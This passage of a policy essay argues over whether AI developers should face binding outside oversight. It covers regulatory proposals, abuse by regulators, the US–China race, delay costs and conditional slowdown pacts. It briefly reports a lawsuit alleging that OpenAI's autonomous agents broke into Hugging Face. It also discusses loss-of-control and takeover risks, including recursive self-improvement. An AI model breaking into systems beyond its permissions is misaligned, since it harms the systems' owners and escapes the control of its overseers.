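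People who suffer harm can still sue. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which alleges that the company violated California's computer crime law and that its agents' autonomy is no defense. If the claim succeeds, developers will have a strong financial reason to keep their agents contained. But a damages claim requires a surviving victim and a company that can pay, so it is least useful against the irreversible harms that the oversight condition concerns.

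### What Amodei wants Congress to do

In June, Amodei proposed regulating advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects.

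This would have given the United States a binding check on releases, but a company could still have used a blocked model internally to build a better one. Amodei's November essay addresses that gap with five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), so the wait would be about long enough for one thorough outside investigation.

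If Congress passed such a law and assigned it to a competent agency, developers would be under binding oversight in the full sense. The proposal is only an outline, however, and Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, usually by protecting them from newcomers. Just Security made a similar charge against the industry in June. It argued that the leading firms have borrowed enormous sums to build AI and want their position protected, and that partnership with the state lets them act as "the adults in the room" while keeping competitors out.

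Part of this charge is weaker than it sounds. Audits are a fixed cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, but a firm that can afford a training run above these thresholds can also afford an audit. The leader would usually be the first to face a waiting period before recursive self-improvement, and rivals could catch up while it waited, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would probably choose a different rule.

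The more serious danger is that developers will influence the details of the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know more than any agency about what a dangerous model looks like, and according to Just Security, the June order names AI developers as the only outside group to help design its framework. A threshold could easily end up just above what the leading developers are doing and just below what a rival plans. The usual remedy is to include smaller developers, independent scientists and critics of the industry, and to publish what each group asked for.

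### When the overseer is worse than the developer

Even if Congress created a strong regulator, the argument for the oversight condition would hold only if the regulator's errors were less dangerous than the developer's. There is good reason to doubt this of a government, because it commands the police and may be able to ignore the courts for a while, whereas a company that abuses its power still has to answer to both.

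The power to withhold approval also gives a government leverage over developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. These might begin with sensible safety measures and later extend to what a model may tell its users. The Center for American Progress, on the opposite side of American politics, raises much the same concern in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The paper describes a hypothetical president who approves models from a company in which his family has invested and holds back those of its competitor, or who names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. Under unpublished rules, he could do both without anyone finding out.

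An oversight regime could also bring about the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent, because a government might want the technology for itself. Just Security points out that under the June order, the government and a few partners could in theory keep a designated model to themselves indefinitely. This would give a small group the strongest capabilities, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

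The June withdrawal is the best available test of these fears, because the government used its power against a company it was fighting in court. Since early 2026 the Department of Defense had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over military uses of its models, so one can read the withdrawal as punishment. But officials had reason to worry about Anthropic's next model regardless of the dispute, because the company itself had kept its first Mythos model from the public over its hacking ability. The government also pressured OpenAI two weeks later, with which it had no comparable dispute, and it let Anthropic's models return.

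I would not expect either reading to persuade someone who holds the other.

 

Even the Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without a published standard or reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a stop is justified or vindictive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. It also reports that even while its models were off the market, Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

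The harm done in June was limited. On the worst reading, a hostile government deprived Anthropic of 19 days of sales and its customers of 19 days of use. A developer that wrongly goes ahead with a dangerous system might do irreversible harm. This difference is a reason to give someone, even someone fallible, the power to stop a developer, as long as that is their only power. The reason is much weaker if officials can trade their permission for political favours or take the model for their own use.

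Governments can also fail by doing nothing. Amodei warns that AI could change beyond recognition in the years Congress takes to pass a law. In 2026 the United States had both problems, as the executive branch acted within days but without rules, which Congress had been too slow to write.

### Limits on the overseer

Most of the proposed remedies are familiar from other kinds of regulation, and the June case helps to show what each would achieve.

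If the law let the government block a model only on narrow grounds, such as Amodei's four risks, it would be unlawful to block one because of its political opinions or those of its developer. Officials who want to punish a company can often find a permitted reason, though, and these limits would not have prevented the June withdrawal, because hacking is one of the four risks.

Published reasons would make such a pretext easier to spot. The government could name the risk, the standard the model failed and the date the order expires. It would have to withhold some of the evidence, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help attackers, but it could show the evidence to judges and a few members of Congress. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override, whatever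 legal authority the government uses.

The 2018 law behind most of the Commerce Department's export controls exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, and few cases reach a judgment within 19 days. A new law could require a judge to review any halt within, say, a week.

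The US Constitution also limits how the government can regulate developers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download. Rules about training probably raise these constitutional problems less directly than rules about publication, which is another reason to oversee training.

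Dividing the power to halt training runs among several bodies makes abuse harder but oversight weaker. Suppose an agency halts 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly halts 10% of safe ones, and a separate panel is equally accurate but makes its errors independently. If both must agree to a halt, they would stop only 1% of safe runs, but also only 64% of dangerous ones. A better arrangement might let the agency impose a short halt alone and require the panel's consent to extend it. The agency could then punish a company only briefly, but it would still halt 80% of dangerous runs at first, and the panel would decide with the extra evidence evaluators gathered during the halt.

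Licensed private evaluators would make the technical judgments instead of officials. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something similar, an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokers who want to deal with the public must join that private organisation, which they fund and a federal agency supervises. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, writes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September.

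A president would find it harder to pressure several private evaluators than one agency head. But if developers could choose among them, the evaluators would compete to be lenient, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did to attract Countrywide. The government or the standards body would therefore have to assign evaluators to companies. Someone with public authority would also have to enforce the evaluators' findings, so private evaluators would reduce, but not remove, the need to trust the government.

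Under all these limits, an overseer would still make mistakes, but it would have to make them in public, and someone could correct them. Developers currently face neither constraint. The June withdrawal is therefore a strong argument against unlimited executive discretion but a weak one against oversight by law. The objection does succeed against anyone who would accept any overseer, however unconstrained. If the only choice were between a company's judgment and a president's secret, unreviewable judgment, it would be far from obvious that the president's was safer.

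### An overseer that wants to race

Even with these limits, the oversight condition has a gap. A government could be independent of its companies and able to bind them, yet still badly want them to reach superintelligence first.

The American government is at least close to this position. The December 2025 order is about winning the AI race, and the Center for American Progress quotes Trump as promising to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. Basu summarizes the terms of the September accord as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

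A government that is itself racing would still be of some use as an overseer. It has strong reasons to stop a model that could break into its own agencies or help a terrorist make a weapon, and the June withdrawal fits that pattern. It has much less reason to stop a training run because the country's lead is coming at the expense of safety. Officials who want to win have the same conflict of interest as the developer, so they would be inclined to read ambiguous evidence the same way.

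The condition should therefore also require that the overseer have no stake in who wins. Nuclear power offers a precedent. After 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained for years that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could likewise keep AI oversight away from the departments that buy AI, promote it or use it in war, and give the overseers fixed terms. But if a president could dismiss them at will, his own wish to race could still influence their decisions, which is much of what Gadinis fears about a regulator under White House control.

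Separating regulation from promotion would reduce the conflict of interest but not end it. Officials with no duty to promote AI would still depend on Congress for their powers and budget, and whenever they considered halting an American training run, they would still have to ask whether a Chinese developer would carry on.

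## Rival countries and the cost of falling behind

Congress could bind every developer in the United States, but it has no power over those in China. Many American officials therefore think restraint at home would give China the lead. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump making a similar claim: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

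In full, the national objection to the oversight condition has four steps:

1. Superintelligence will give a decisive advantage to the first country that has it.
2. An authoritarian country would use that advantage to dominate the others and make its own rule permanent.
3. Such a country will not wait, and no treaty could make it wait.
4. So a democratic country's developers must get there first, even if nobody oversees them properly.

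The classic statement of the first three steps is *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects vast numbers of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If AI improves itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. He argues that even nuclear weapons would not protect the country that fell behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors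 for each of its missiles.

He considers a safety treaty unrealistic. The arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating gained nothing. With superintelligence, a secret crash programme lasting a few months could give the cheater a decisive advantage.

### How decisive would the advantage be?

A country with superintelligence could probably defeat one that had only today's AI, but it might not be able to defeat a rival six months behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Level 30 might be decisive against level 15 but not against level 29. If so, the size of a country's lead matters more than whether it finishes first.

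They give several reasons to doubt that anyone would get that far ahead. Military strength depends partly on how many drones and other weapons a country can manufacture, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. A rival that saw defeat coming could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Self-improving AI might open a large gap before anyone could respond, but it would also leave the least time to keep the AI under control, and a government that lost control of its AI would have no advantage.

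Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, and a decisive advantage remains possible enough for a government to plan for. But the objection holds only if such an advantage is likely. If the loser of the race could catch up a year later, losing would be a serious setback but wouldn't end the country's independence, and racing without oversight would be much harder to justify.

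### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the first premise but argue that it undermines the conclusion. If superintelligence would make other countries' nuclear deterrents useless, and their governments know this, China cannot safely let the United States finish building it. A cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories might look less dangerous to the Chinese government than waiting.

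If China can steal the results of an American project, the project produces no lasting lead, but if China cannot steal them, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing country to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and the country does not need to beat them. The country might keep its project secret, which is hard when the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

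If the same premise is true, losing control would be both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat any army would be especially dangerous to lose control of, and a country could pull that far ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even if the safeguards worked, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own citizens as well as over China, and could use it to end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

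The risk of war is the least certain part of this. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing, especially while many politicians still see superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. They also point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would worsen a dispute that could already lead to war.

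Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries deter one another from building superintelligence. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, each country would threaten to disable any project that tried, through covert sabotage if possible and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but would not last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. If companies also learned to stop cyberattacks, countries would have only missiles left to use, and one might fire them because it had misjudged what was happening inside a building.

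Katzke and Futerman concede that a government might still find it rational to race. In their example, American officials think there is a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, racing halves the risk. But that is true only if an American success would remove the threat from China entirely. Suppose that after a success there was still a 12% chance that a war or a stolen model led to an equally bad result. The risk of racing would then be 10% + (0.9 × 12%) = 20.8%, slightly more than the 20% risk of holding back.

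The example also treats domination and extinction as equally bad, and people have long disagreed about that. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance with humanity.

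### Whether holding back can pay

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, in which each holds back if it expects the other to. In their invented example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. A country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above one in two. A country therefore needs more trust in its rival if it thinks a race would be less harmful, and a government that considers loss of control unlikely will need a great deal.

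Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use less favourable numbers. In their table, a country gets 3 if both hold back and also 3 if it races alone, because they doubt that winning would bring domination. It gets 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. A country therefore gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but loses by holding back if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. Their argument for restraint therefore depends on each country's choice affecting its rival's, which the table leaves out. An American sprint could convince Beijing that it has to sprint too, while restraint, combined with offers of cooperation or threats, could make a Chinese race less likely.

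This is plausible, since the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on arms control while they were rivals. It is also the part of the argument that depends most on what China wants.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see no clear public sign that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Neither country keeps its AI work as secret as nuclear weapons work was. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that researchers still moved between the two countries, that governments spent relatively little on the most advanced systems, and that anyone could download many of the leading models. A country that expected superintelligence to decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to give away its best models. Both papers cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States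 had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

The United States doesn't consistently act as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. This is a serious programme, although Anthropic alone has committed to spend more than that in a single year. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of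 August 2025 instead emphasises spreading AI through industry and public services. That could be a sincere preference, or a sensible way for a country short of the best chips to prepare for a later race.

Aschenbrenner expected China to start late and compared it to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT appeared but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so he thought it could outbuild America once its leaders decided to. If he is right, China's calm in 2026 is weak evidence about what it would do in 2028, especially if American leaders keep saying that whoever wins AI wins everything.

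Beijing also has practical ways to restrain AI companies. Since 2023 it has required them to register generative AI services with regulators before releasing them to the public. The rules are largely about political content and the regulators answer to the Communist Party, so they are far from the oversight the condition calls for. But a government that can stop a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen Square could also stop a training run if it wanted to. In September 2026 both governments were voicing concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

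### How far behind is it?

By some measures, Chinese developers have almost caught up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report on research by Bloomberg Intelligence, put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. One Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

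However, the gap in test scores can shrink even if rivals remain just as many months behind, because the best models' lead in points has to narrow as they approach the maximum score. The gap in time matters more for the national objection, and the outlook on that measure is less favorable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, under pressures that include export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

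Nine months would still be a short lead by Aschenbrenner's standards. He wanted the democracies to lead by about two years so that they could use part of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He warned that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety" and that even a narrow victory might bring the world close to destroying itself. By his reasoning, American developers do not have the lead that was supposed to make racing safe.

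China's strength is also spread across many companies. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns ranking near the top. An American company can't end the competition by beating one of them. If China wanted to restrain its AI industry, it would have to control far more developers than the United States would.

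### Copying and stealing from the leader

Followers can catch up quickly because they don't have to discover everything themselves. In distillation, for example, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only a paying customer's access to the stronger model, and is much cheaper than working out how to get such answers in the first place.

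Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that some developers already faced accusations of copying competitors' models through distillation. They also cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who point to diminishing returns from extra computing power and data, which make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Distillation has limits, though, because the copying company still needs chips and skilled engineers, and it cannot query a model that the leader keeps private.

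Thieves can steal private models too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a leading state. They place AI companies at level two or three and doubt that any company could reach four or five within a few months. A thief may not even need the model, because Aschenbrenner thinks an insider could explain the most important algorithms in an hour-long phone call.

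When a rival can copy the leader's advances, a faster leader also speeds up its rival. Suppose the leader's AI gains 10 points of capability a year and a follower copies each gain six months later, so that the follower is always 5 points behind. If the leader doubles its speed, its lead grows to 10 points, but the follower now gains 20 points a year too, without any extra effort. The follower would then reach a dangerous capability 40 points above the leader's starting level in two and a half years instead of four and a half. The larger lead could matter in a war, but the leader still has only six months to make a system safe before its rival has one like it.

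Real followers also do their own research, so slowing down would not stop them completely. Even so, anyone who fears China should want binding rules on security. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that American companies' security was so poor that China could trivially infiltrate them, and he wanted the government to lock them down. Good security costs money and slows researchers, so a developer under pressure from its American rivals has a reason to put it off. An overseer could require all American developers to improve security at the same time, without giving any of them an advantage.

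### The cost of waiting

Racing could also be justified without a foreign rival. If superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, delaying it would mean that more people die or stay poor. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a risky operation and a condition that will eventually kill them.

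His simplest model assumes that people alive today have another 40 years to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

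These figures compare launching now with never launching, which is not the choice a developer faces under oversight. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often best, usually for no more than a few years. Waiting helps least when safety research is so fast that a short delay is enough, or so slow that a long one achieves little. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system.

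The models probably overestimate the harm of a short delay. They assume everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years but is about three times the actual death rate, since most people alive are fairly young. By a direct count, a 90-day review, at the upper end of what Amodei has proposed, would lead to about 15 million deaths if superintelligence could have prevented every death from its first day. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a review that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.8%, would save slightly more lives than that on average, and so would be worth the wait. The delay would actually lead to fewer deaths, because new treatments take time to test and distribute.

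Delay also harms people, especially the old, the sick and the very poor, who Bostrom notes have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose if it goes wrong. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would therefore accept more risk. But his calculations leave out future generations, who would never exist if the gamble failed. Counting them would greatly strengthen the case for caution.

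The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring speed, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes that, at 58, he worries about whether AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom says his models do not imply any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, several of which support the objection about rival countries. Work might move to less scrupulous countries, governments might exempt their military projects, or a country might sign an agreement and cheat.

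But his results favour oversight more than racing. A patient who needs a risky operation still wants to choose the date and to know that the surgeon will stop if the tests look bad. Similarly, safety tests in Bostrom's model are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. He recommends pausing once the system is finished, when the developer would have strong commercial reasons to release it and would most need someone else to enforce the pause.

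### What a fear of China justifies

Even if the United States must stay ahead of China, as the national objection holds, it can do so without Anthropic staying ahead of OpenAI. The oversight condition applies to developers, and a government that fears China can put all of its own under the same rules at once, so that none loses ground to another by obeying. The country then loses ground only to the extent that the rules slow the whole American industry relative to China's.

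A 90-day wait for review would use up a third of a nine-month lead and all of a three-month one, and developers would face another wait with each much stronger model. But an overseer can adjust to the threat from rivals by shortening its reviews, running them alongside training, or allowing a particular risk because the alternative is worse. If the concerns about China are right, they give developers a strong case to make to the overseer, but they don't justify having no overseer.

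A developer is also badly placed to judge the threat, because it lacks intelligence sources in China and profits if the threat is serious. It cannot negotiate with a foreign government either. The state can both gather intelligence and negotiate. But fear of a foreign rival makes it harder to create an overseer with no stake in who wins, and this may be the objection's greatest practical effect.

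Competing countries can still help each other with safety. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This benefited the United States because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. An American developer that found a reliable way to control superintelligence would have the same reason to want Chinese developers to use it. However, better safeguards might also tempt a cautious rival to go faster.

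### When the objection would succeed

The objection is strongest when a government refuses to provide oversight and a developer must decide how to proceed without it. We can use invented numbers to illustrate what would have to be true for it to hold in that case. Suppose a developer that races without oversight has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and that waiting for proper oversight would reduce this chance to 10% but also make the developer less likely to win. Let r be the chance that a rival's victory ends in disaster, either because the rival loses control of its AI or because it uses the AI to dominate everyone else.

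| How close the rival is | Developer's chance of winning without oversight | Its chance with oversight | Racing without oversight is safer if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 95% | 93% | Never |
| Some way behind | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Very close | 60% | 30% | 20% |

In the middle row, racing carries a total risk of (0.8 × 15%) + 0.2r and waiting carries (0.7 × 10%) + 0.3r, which are equal when r is 50%. If the rival is far behind, waiting is safer even if the rival's victory would certainly be a disaster. If the rival is very close, it need only be somewhat more dangerous than the unsupervised developer for the objection to succeed. A hostile government or a reckless developer could easily be that dangerous, and a rival that was both hostile and reckless almost certainly would be.

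Two further conditions must hold. First, the rival must be going ahead whatever anyone else does, since otherwise racing may create the threat it is supposed to meet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unrealistic to be certain of this, and they take no position on what a country should do if it were certain. Second, the developer's speed must produce a lead that the rival can't simply copy or steal, since otherwise there is little point in taking the extra risk.

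As of December 2026, Chinese developers are close enough to make the objection serious. But there is little evidence that their government is racing to superintelligence and even less that it would carry on regardless, and American companies cannot reliably protect what they build. Some of this could change quickly. If China stopped publishing its best models, moved its leading researchers into a secret state programme and began building data centres far larger than its companies could use, the case for treating the situation as an emergency would be much stronger. American intelligence agencies would probably notice the construction long before an AI company did.

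## Making restraint conditional on what others do

A developer that fears losing to a worse rival can promise to slow down if its rivals do, rather than race or stop alone. Meanwhile, it can work for rules that would bind both it and its rivals. Such a promise would answer the complaint that one company's restraint achieves little, because the company would slow down only when others did too.

Suppose Anthropic announced that it would not start a larger training run for six months from 1 March, provided that OpenAI and Google made the same promise by 1 February. Anyone could see whether the other two had made the promise, but it would be harder to tell whether all three kept it. No company would trust a rival's verdict, so they would need an outside judge with access to evidence, such as records of what each company's chips were doing.

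They would also have to agree in advance what happens if one of them cheats. If the other two go back to racing, a single breach ends the agreement. Instead, the agreement could let the other two match the cheat's extra training but not exceed it, or require each developer to deposit money that it would forfeit by cheating.

The nuclear powers once tried restraint of this kind. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections, each on the understanding that the others would stop too. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, ending a moratorium of almost three years, and cited the French tests among its reasons. In 1963 the three countries that had paused testing signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, which were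 the hardest to detect from a distance.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to help a careful rival that gets close to AGI first, which is the clearest conditional promise any developer has made. It wanted to keep the last stage of development from becoming a race that left no time for safety. The promise covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

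Anthropic arguably now fits this description. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, and it narrowly leads the field. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about AGI's arrival.

OpenAI has several possible answers. It is about as close to AGI as Anthropic, so it can deny that anyone else will get there first. It decides for itself which rivals are value-aligned, and it could reasonably doubt that a company accused of racing by its own staff qualifies. The two-year figure is only an example. If AGI has already arrived, the promise may even have expired, because it covers only the race to AGI.

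OpenAI probably has the better argument about the clause's wording. But it wrote the clause to prevent a late-stage race between developers that care about safety, and it is now in one. The promise was always unlikely to stop OpenAI, because its trigger is loose and OpenAI decides whether it has been met.

OpenAI's charter was still on its website in June 2026, but the five guiding principles that Altman (2026) listed that April in *Our principles* did not include the promise to stand aside. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The statement does not specify when such a period would begin or what OpenAI would have to do.

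Keeping the 2018 promise would not satisfy the oversight condition either. One developer would stop competing and help another, which would then have a longer lead but no additional oversight.

### Promises and requests in 2026

Much of what AI companies and their staff have said about slowing down since July 2026 is a request for someone else to act. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the option of a slowdown, but did not yet ask for one or promise to slow down themselves.

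Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* added comments. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures by the time Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, signed. He warned that the idea works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

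Amodei published a three-step plan in September. In the first step, the only one that was a promise, Anthropic would host embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

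ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the global agreements Amodei has in mind, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

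Altman agreed within a day that developers needed to pace frontier development, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Demis Hassabis also backed the call, according to Axios. Of the three, only Altman committed his company to anything, and OpenAI has begun to keep his promise. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November that it was starting a pilot with METR and three other groups.

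Anthropic told investors that it would not go much further alone. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as committing it only to the evaluators unless the whole industry joins in. By his account, Anthropic also describes self-improving AI in the filing as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. That makes it awkward for the company to ask for a limit on how fast this technology develops.

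A month later, Anthropic slowed down a little anyway. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to improve the next. The difference between that and 14 days shows roughly how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait if its rivals have to wait too.

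On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that labs agree on a series of thresholds and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. This would make a threshold easier to define, but later training and better tools can make a model much more useful without improving its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still pull ahead.

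| Source | What it promised | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | To stop competing with a careful project close to AGI, and help it | Nothing |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing | American support for tools to slow the whole field |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Joint limits among democracies, then agreements with authoritarian states |
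| Altman, September 2026 | Evaluators inside OpenAI | Federal safety standards |
| Musk, September 2026 | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay | A law with a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Not to build superintelligence at the cost of human control | Shared limits on capability |

Only OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Anthropic makes a similar promise in its safety policy, to delay a dangerous model if all relevant competitors are equally careful, but Anthropic decides whether they are.

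### Competition law

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Even offering such an agreement can be illegal. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, which had told investors on a public call that it would stop undercutting its only rival, and would start again if the rival did not follow. A developer's public promise to slow down if its competitors do has the same structure, though its purpose is very different.

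Courts also refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so developers that made an unlawful pact could not sue a member that broke it.

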